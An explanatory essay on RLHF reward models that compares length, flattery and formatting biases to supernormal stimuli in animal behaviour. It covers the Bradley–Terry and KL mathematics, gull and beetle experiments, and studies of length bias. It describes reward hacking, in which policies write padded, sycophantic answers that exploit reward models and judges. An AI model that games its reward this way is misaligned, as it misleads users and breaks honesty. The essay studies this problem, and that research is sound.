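# Length, flattery and formatting exploits in RLHF: are they supernormal stimuli for reward models?

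## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick which of two answers they like better, so developers collect many such choices. They use them to fit a second network that gives any answer a single score, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, calls the choices a proxy signal because they stand in for preferences that no one can model precisely. RLHF has made chatbots more useful, but it has also made them prone to long answers, agreement, praise, confident wording, lists and headers.

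A short, correct answer to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." A longer answer praises the user for asking such an insightful question, then gives a numbered list of benefits, padding each item with remarks about aerobic activity, resistance training and cortisol. A reader learns little more about exercise from it. The short answer comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), and the long one combines examples from the same paper, which exaggerates one feature at a time. In tests on the paper's single-feature pairs, reward models and language models acting as judges favored the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time.

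Training might favour the second answer even though no developer intends a model to flatter people about exercise. Following a human choice through each step of the process helps show why.

### The pipeline

The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised training produces a model that already behaves like an assistant and serves as the reference point for the later stages.

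Next, the team sampled between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs, each labelled with a winner and a loser, are the preference data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have labelled roughly one pair in four differently.

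The team then trained a reward model on the pairs. They replaced the last layer of the supervised model with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To test how well reward models predict the choices of people outside their training data, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted about 72% of choices by the contractors in their training data and about 70% of choices by the group left out. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

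In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each finished answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one read these answers during training. Developers can collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the process, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

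Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and his co-authors listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the faults that remained.

### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is a yes or a no, and the policy needs a number. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

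P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores higher, its chance is about 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used summaries of Reddit posts, describes the reward model as predicting the log odds that raters will judge a summary the better one.

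Training uses the formula to infer scores from the human choices. For every pair in the data, it penalises the reward model by −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The penalty is about 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang's team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

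This penalty doesn't depend on why the rater chose an answer. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best fit then scores the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher, whether the raters valued the extra detail or just took length as a sign of effort. A feature that happened to correlate with good answers can earn points in the same way, even if no rater cared about it.

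Fitting a single score to a person's preferences relies on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which holds when the preferences meet certain consistency conditions. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF points out that rater preferences meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Training therefore treats a point gained through a pleasant tone the same as a point gained through accuracy.

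### Optimising the policy

If training maximised the score and did nothing else, the policy could wander into any text that happened to score well, gibberish included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref the supervised model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy writes to a prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and his colleagues give two reasons for the term: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the output near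 the answers that the reward model saw in training.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π*. The objective then rearranges to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions match, the best available policy is π* itself. PPO approximates this solution; it does not compute it.

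The exponential can turn a small score gap into a large change in how often the policy flatters. In the exercise example, suppose the supervised model writes the plain answer 1,000 times as often as the flattering one, and the flattering one scores one point higher, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning a single comparison. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.7, so the plain answer is still about 370 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, about 22,000, which makes the flattering answer 22 times as likely as the plain one. If these were the only two possible answers, the policy would flatter about 96% of the time.

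Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution (their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation). They conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. Any trait that is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers becomes more common, and the source of the bias is the reward.

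Developers can also use preference data without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a developer leaves the model's weights unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation and greater divergence from the original model. This divergence is usually estimated as log N − (N − 1)/N, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be quite different.

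Rafailov's team introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving the equation above for r gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The policy then carries an implicit reward, which has much the same weaknesses as a separate reward model.

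A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use judges to rank finished models and to label preference data in place of people. The labels can carry the same biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled pairs of answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy (agreement or praise beyond what the facts or merits support). The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

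### Why the score is only a stand-in

In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert fairly describes a reward model's accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". Raters are mostly not the users, and can only infer from a prompt what help its writer wanted. The reward model then approximates the raters' judgments, imperfectly even on answers like those they compared.

The reward model learns from comparisons between a particular set of sampled answers, but optimisation is meant to change what the policy writes, so the model then has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate the danger with length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. A reward model could fit that data perfectly by scoring length, and it would keep adding points for length well after extra words stopped helping.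 They add in a footnote that this was a real problem in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

The same paper describes another way this result can arise. Length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that adds words without adding information then earns more reward without improving the answer. This can happen at ordinary lengths as well as extreme ones, because length itself never made the answers good. Which of the two accounts fits a given feature is an empirical question, and it bears directly on whether an exaggerated answer exaggerates something that makes answers good or something that only correlates with quality.

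More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat true human preference as an unobserved "gold" reward and ask how far a policy can usefully move when its proxy reward is learned from M comparisons. They proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, and tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. By this result, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 units. Optimising past that point risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

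Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and distinguishes cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where an agent bypasses the task through a bug or gap in its environment. Flattery about exercise is an example of the first, because the policy only writes answers that the rule scores highly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In their example, the owner of a household robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher than one that cleans the other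 two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. They also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is a strict standard, and a hackable proxy may still do a lot of good under light optimisation. Finding that a reward model is hackable is therefore no surprise, and the interesting questions are which features a policy exploits and how much optimisation it takes before the harm shows.

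Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. Stiennon's team saw this with their summaries. Raters liked the results of light optimisation, but heavy optimisation eventually produced scores that ran opposite to the raters' preferences.

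In the study of animal behaviour, a supernormal stimulus is an object that exaggerates a natural cue and draws a stronger response than the real thing. Are long, flattering, confident and heavily formatted answers supernormal stimuli for reward models, exaggerating features that were associated with quality in the preference data?

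## What is a supernormal stimulus, and how is one recognised?

The idea comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, where Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist and one of the field's founders, did much of the early work. He held that an inborn response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest even when it can sense them. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) cites David Lack's finding that a robin defending its territory attacks a loose tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is still brown.

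The tuft is a crude object that carries the right cue, a normal shade of red. The experiment did not show that it angered robins more than a live rival would. A supernormal stimulus has to provoke a stronger response than the natural object does, and showing that requires comparing the two directly.

### Gull chicks and a red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the painted one.

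Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck took this further in 1950 by showing newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counting the pecks. Some changes, such as a long, narrow bill, raised the count. The most effective object looked very little like a gull. It was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip.

Textbook accounts simplify this work. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) went back to the tests of patch colour and found that the original chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed this on having shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted his figures to allow for this but never ran the corrected experiment. Ten Cate's team ran both versions with replicas of the models. When they showed red more often, it did not come first, because the chicks lost interest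 in it disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first, as Tinbergen had concluded, and the order of the others stayed the same.

That replication concerned the patch. The most detailed evidence on the rod comes from a Cardiff doctoral thesis on a closely related species, the lesser black-backed gull. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation. They proposed that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, and that a thin red rod might exaggerate that view, because from that angle the bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a long red streak.

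Ross-Smith gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent three things to peck at: a flat card head in profile, a card head drawn from below, and a red knitting needle 3 mm thick with three white stripes. The needle drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds, the profile 17.1 and the view from below 16.2. The needle's lead of about 27% over the profile confirms the supernormal effect. But if the explanation were right, the view from below should have drawn more pecks than the profile, and it didn't. The needle's advantage also grew as the chicks got older, though the explanation only concerns their first feed. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red patch also show supernormal pecking.

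### Large eggs and beer bottles

Egg size is a simpler case, because the exaggerated feature is one that every egg has. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described offering an oystercatcher a choice between an egg of its own species' size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long as the gull's. The bird chose the largest most of the time. In similar tests on herring gulls, Gerard Baerends and his co-workers placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the bird preferred. The gulls also favoured eggs larger than their own.

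Exaggerating a stimulus does not always strengthen the response. Tinbergen found that herring gulls would sit on blue, yellow, black or white eggs but threw out red objects of any kind. A gull given a wooden egg of normal shape painted bright red repeatedly began to sit down, then pecked at the egg instead, because the shape prompted it to sit and the colour prompted it to peck.

The best-known case outside birds is the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha*. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, so they set four of the short brown bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two had attracted beetles, and six males in total mounted the bottles. The males stayed until the researchers pulled them off, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that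 the beetles were responding to the colour and to the light reflected from small bumps in the glass, which resembles the reflection from a female's pitted wing cases.

Female jewel beetles are larger than males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel Beetle's Misplaced Affection Has Deadly Consequences*. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne and Rentz explained that males evolved to prefer the largest, brownest females, and a beer bottle is larger and browner than any female. Their explanation is plausible, and they called the bottles supernormal in their original note. The study shows that males mistake bottles for mates, but it did not test whether they prefer bottles by placing one beside a live female and counting the males that went to each.

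### How separate cues add up

An object can be supernormal without exaggerating any single feature very far, because an animal may respond to several cues at once. Alfred Seitz studied a cichlid fish whose males fight on sight. The strength of their attack on a dummy depended on how many of the right cues it carried, and it made little difference which ones. Tinbergen translated Seitz's name for this as the "rule of heterogeneous summation". Tinbergen's own example was the grayling butterfly, whose males chase females that are dark, close and fluttering. A white model that glided past drew few chases, and painting it dark increased the chases about as much as making it flutter.

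Ross-Smith measured the sum directly. She added one feature of the rod at a time to the plain card head and showed each version to 22 chicks, along with the rod itself.

| Object | Pecks per 30 seconds | Gain over the plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 | – |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
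| Striped red rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 that the rod gained with all four features together. Unlike Seitz's cues, these features had very unequal weights. The stripes accounted for more than half of the total and thinness for almost none of it.

Ross-Smith then left out one of the four features at a time. Leaving out the stripes reduced pecking the most, as expected from the first test. But the plain head now drew 20.1 pecks, nearly twice as many as before, and the rod, with 22.0, no longer had a reliable lead. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks, surrounded by attractive objects, had become more ready to peck at anything. Tinbergen had warned in 1948 that a weak dummy shown soon after a strong one can draw more of a response because the animal is still excited by the strong one. Across Ross-Smith's three experiments, the rod's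 advantage over the same card head ranged from about 9% to 100%, so any claim that an animal responds more to an object than to the real thing depends partly on what else the animal has just seen. The card head was also only a substitute for a living parent, whose bill moves as well.

The stripes are the most powerful part of the most famous supernormal stimulus, but they don't fit the usual definition well. No gull in this group has white stripes on its bill, so they don't exaggerate anything on a parent. Ross-Smith tentatively suggests that chicks peck at the rod as food. Lesser black-backed gulls on Flat Holm, the island where she worked, bring their young reddish, segmented ragworms, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks of another gull species peep at model heads but stay fairly quiet while pecking at rods. She could not rule out that stripes simply happen to excite a chick's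 visual system. Simulated neural networks can also develop such accidental preferences.

### Peak shift

Experimental psychologists found a version of the supernormal stimulus effect in trained animals, which can respond most strongly to a stimulus they have never met. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with greenish light of 550 nanometres (nm), but not when the light had a slightly longer wavelength. When he then tested them on a range of colours, pigeons that had seen only the rewarded light in training pecked most at 550 nm, but those that had also learned about the unrewarded light pecked most at around 540 nm, a colour that had never earned them a reward. This movement of the strongest response past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, is called peak shift.

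The traditional explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937, uses two overlapping curves. Reward builds up a tendency to respond that is highest at 550 nm and spreads to similar colours. The absence of reward builds up a weaker tendency to hold back, highest at the unrewarded wavelength, which also spreads. The animal's response is the first minus the second. With invented numbers and an unrewarded light of 560 nm, the sum looks like this:

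| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 nm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 530 nm | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 540 nm | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 570 nm | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At 550 nm the pigeon's tendency to peck is strongest, but its tendency not to peck is also fairly strong. At 540 nm the first is slightly weaker and most of the second is gone, so the net response is higher. At 530 nm too little of the original training carries over. The subtraction correctly predicts the direction of the shift but not the height of the new peak. In the table the new peak is lower than the 100 that reward alone would produce, whereas Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than the comparison birds did at 550 nm.

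Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe how an animal with this kind of training favours an exaggerated version of the rewarded stimulus, but only up to a point.

### Errors on one side only

No experimenter trains gulls to prefer certain eggs, and incubator-hatched chicks peck at the rod without training. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that natural selection can produce the same bias when only errors in one direction reduce fitness.

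Suppose a gull sometimes has to choose between a healthy egg and a smaller object, such as a stunted egg or a pebble. Birds that favour the smaller object raise fewer chicks, so selection pushes the preference towards larger sizes. No gull lays an egg twice the normal length, so a bird that would choose one raises no fewer chicks, and selection does not correct the weakness. In Hanson's terms, the small objects correspond to the unrewarded light, and no unrewarded stimulus on the other side pulls the preference back. The weakness appears only when somebody puts a giant egg on the nest rim. The same account fits the beetles, since a male that preferred the largest brown object in sight would have done well as long as the largest brown objects were females.

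Staddon's argument also suggests where to look for undiscovered weaknesses. A cue is open to exaggeration if the animals' past included harmful examples with too little of it but none with too much. A reward model's equivalent of that past is its preference data. If the losing answers were often too short and hardly ever too long, training would have done little to stop the model's scores from rising with length.

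Peak shift results from an individual's training, while the gull's egg preference is inherited, and researchers long treated them as separate subjects. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments from both traditions on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. The patterns were much the same whether an animal had learned its response or inherited it, and whether the stimulus was a sight or a sound. If they are right, a reward model's lack of an evolutionary past does not by itself undermine the comparison with supernormal stimuli. The comparison depends on the model having acquired its responses from a limited set of examples and then having to judge new ones.

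Not everyone treats learned and inborn biases as entirely the same. Ross-Smith describes them as ends of a continuum, and notes an argument that peak shift can only exaggerate a trait the animal already knows, whereas an inborn bias can favour something new. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males wearing an artificial crest. Males of their species have no crest, so this preference can't be an exaggeration of anything valuable the females have encountered in them.

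### Peaked and open-ended responses

How much exaggerating a stimulus can strengthen the response depends on the shape of the response curve. Ghirlanda and Enquist distinguish two main shapes. Changing a feature such as wavelength stimulates some receptor cells more and others less, so total stimulation stays roughly constant. The response then peaks close to the familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. Changing intensity, such as loudness, raises or lowers total stimulation. In that case the response often keeps climbing, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than anything familiar.

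A small model shows where the difference comes from. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum, over all receptors, of the two activations multiplied together:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

To rank a new stimulus s, they take its overlap with the rewarded stimulus s₊ and subtract its overlap with the unrewarded one s₋:

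d(s) = s·s₊ − s·s₋.

In a simple example, an ear has two receptors. One responds to the background and always reads 0.5. The other responds to loudness and reads 0.4 for the unrewarded sound and 0.6 for the rewarded one. The rewarded sound then scores (0.25 + 0.36) − (0.25 + 0.24) = 0.12. A louder sound that the animal has never heard, with a loudness reading of 0.9, scores (0.25 + 0.54) − (0.25 + 0.36) = 0.18. The new sound scores higher than the rewarded one, and the score keeps rising with loudness until the receptor reaches its limit. The scores predict the order of the responses but not their size.

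If the quieter sound is the rewarded one, the signs reverse and even quieter sounds get the strongest response. Experiments on rats support this. One group learned to respond to noise at 87 decibels and not at 78, and another group learned the opposite. Responses rose with loudness in the first group and fell with it in the second. The direction of the exaggeration therefore depends on how the rewarded stimulus differs from the unrewarded one, and the exaggerated stimulus can be less intense than the rewarded one.

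Chicks pecked most at Ross-Smith's rod when it was of intermediate thickness. She tried seven diameters on 54 chicks and counted 13.3 pecks at 1 mm, 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5 mm, and 15.7 at 12 mm. The response to the number of stripes levelled off instead. Given two parallel strips of red card, one with three 3 mm stripes and one plain, ten chicks pecked on average 16.3 times at the striped strip and 1.4 times at the plain one. But chicks did not consistently peck more at a strip with stripes along its whole length than at one with three.

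If Ross-Smith had stopped at 3 mm, thickness would have looked like a cue without an upper limit. In *Endless forms of sexual selection*, Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019) guard against this mistake by defining a preference as open-ended if it shows no decline *within the interval considered*. They also describe a weaker effect, area shift, in which exaggerated versions of the rewarded stimulus do better than equally distant understated ones, but none does better than the original. The length-scoring reward model that Gao and his co-authors imagined would have an open-ended preference.

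### Four conditions

These experiments suggest four conditions for calling an object a supernormal stimulus:

1. The cue went with something valuable in the setting where the response formed.
2. The object carries the cue beyond the range that occurred in that setting.
3. The object draws a stronger response than the real thing.
4. The object lacks the value.

The first condition separates an exaggerated cue from an arbitrary quirk. Egg size meets this condition. Ross-Smith cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs hatch bigger and in better condition, so preferring larger eggs is beneficial within the natural range. The auklets' preference for crests does not meet it, at least as far as their own species is concerned, and the white stripes on the rod meet it only if chicks mistake them for the segments of a worm. For a reward model, the setting is the preference data, so length and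 friendliness meet the condition only if raters' preference for longer or friendlier answers tracked quality there. If raters favoured those answers for no good reason, the model has learned a bias, and exaggeration has little to do with the problem.

Checking the second condition requires knowing the natural range. The robin's tuft of feathers fails this condition because it is no redder than a robin. A 400-word answer is not an exaggeration if the raters often compared answers of that length, even if the reward model scores it too high.

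Meeting the third condition takes a fair comparison, which the beetle study didn't provide. Tinbergen recommended comparing two objects that differ in only one feature. He cautioned that an animal in a high state of arousal will respond to almost anything, so a strong response to a dummy proves little on its own. Offering two dummies side by side can also mislead, because one may excite the animal while the other receives the response because it is nearer. Reward models are easier to test, since they have no state of arousal and score each answer separately. It is harder to choose the real thing to compare with an exaggerated answer, but it should be a good answer to the same question with an ordinary amount of the feature.

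The fourth condition, that the responder loses out by responding, is the easiest to overlook. A wooden egg will never hatch, and a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick because of its large gape and intense calls raises no young of its own by doing so. Female widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, but those males can still father chicks, so it is not obvious that the females have lost anything. Similarly, a long answer that raters prefer because it contains more correct and useful information would fail this condition, however high its score.

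## How much does length raise the reward?

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. Several teams noticed in the early years of RLHF that training made answers longer, but they mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length accounted for most of the reward gained during training in two of their three experiments.

### Where the reward came from

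The experiments used three kinds of preference data. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on the Stack Exchange websites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counted as the loser. The team trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to optimise a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

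After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Before PPO, the WebGPT model explained in one sentence that adults don't roll out of bed because they have learned to keep still in their sleep. After PPO, its answer was about six times as long. It claimed that adults "remain upright while sleeping", listed falling out of bed as a reason people don't fall out of bed, and recommended medication for those who do. But the longer answer was sometimes better. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added another paragraph.

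Some questions need longer answers than others, so Singhal's team sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the linear correlation between length and reward score within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. Suppose a reward model gives every short answer 0 and every long answer 1. A policy that goes from writing 20% long answers to 80% raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.8, even though neither its short answers nor its long ones have improved. The comparison within bands would show no gain.

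Only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained when the team compared answers of similar length, versus 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length before training, so the policy had less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

Training had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few answers from before and after training fell into the same length band, so the team repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. At equal length, 15% of the reward gain then remained on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The method also attributes to length any gain from things that come with it, such as covering more of the question.

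### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and his co-authors then discarded the learned reward model and paid the policy for length alone. The new reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target that they set for each dataset. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned the maximum of 1. A panel of language models, prompted to imitate human raters, compared the results with the answers of the model before PPO. As a further check, the team drew eight answers from that starting model and kept the longest.

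| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

*Share of comparisons won against the starting model, with average length in brackets.*

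A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges' preference for longer answers could explain some of this, but not all. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than what the length reward produced, yet it won only about half the time. Singhal's team suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. The easiest ways to add length, such as repetition, would have moved the policy far from its starting point, so it may have had to become more descriptive instead. If so, a moderate push towards length brought some real improvement, as one would expect if length is a natural cue to quality.

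### A slight preference in the data

The strong correlations came from a fairly weak bias toward longer answers in the preference data. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models predicted the winner 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time, respectively. Always picking the longer answer would have achieved roughly half of each model's advantage over chance.

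To see how a slight imbalance could have such a large effect, Singhal and his co-authors tracked every training pair over several passes through the data, recording the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The longer answer was the preferred one in most of the pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter answer was preferred in nearly all of those it ranked confidently but wrongly. The team concluded that a small set of easy examples probably taught the models to rely on length, because the remaining pairs contained no pattern as easy to learn.

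They also removed pairs until long and short answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 while accuracy stayed at 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the pairs this way therefore doesn't guarantee a reward model that is neutral about length.

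### Longer answers without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, but the policy can still learn to write much longer answers than those in the pairs. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which the winning answers were only slightly longer than the losing ones: 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in a set of Anthropic dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further from its starting model, produced longer answers.

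These results bear on the second condition for a supernormal stimulus, that the object carries the cue beyond its natural range. Winning responses were 5% to 8% longer than losing ones, but output length then doubled.

Park's team also calculated the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), for the training answers and the policy's own answers. Length explained almost none of the variation in this reward on the training answers, but 30–46% on the policy's own. They interpret this as a length bias that appears only outside the training distribution. A test on held-out pairs from the same dataset could easily miss such a bias, just as watching a gull with normal eggs would not reveal its preference for giant ones.

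The way implicit reward is calculated could explain part of that percentage. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the policy wrote the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the starting model does. Longer answers would then get more implicit reward even if the policy had no preference for length, so the doubled answers are better evidence of a length bias than the correlation is.

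### Judges that reward detail

Language-model judges also favored longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, used a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself, changing only its instructions. The model won 64.3% of comparisons with its normal answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. The win rate of a weaker model, Claude 2.1, rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it was told to give more detail, which took it past a model that had beaten it under normal instructions.

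To correct for this, Dubois and his co-authors fitted a statistical model to the judge's decisions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction).

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The first term represents the model's strength and the last represents the instruction's difficulty. The number φ measures how strongly the judge's decisions follow length, and tanh makes each additional word count for less. Setting the middle term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

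After this correction, the concise version won 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The models that dropped furthest were open ones trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues took as a sign that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

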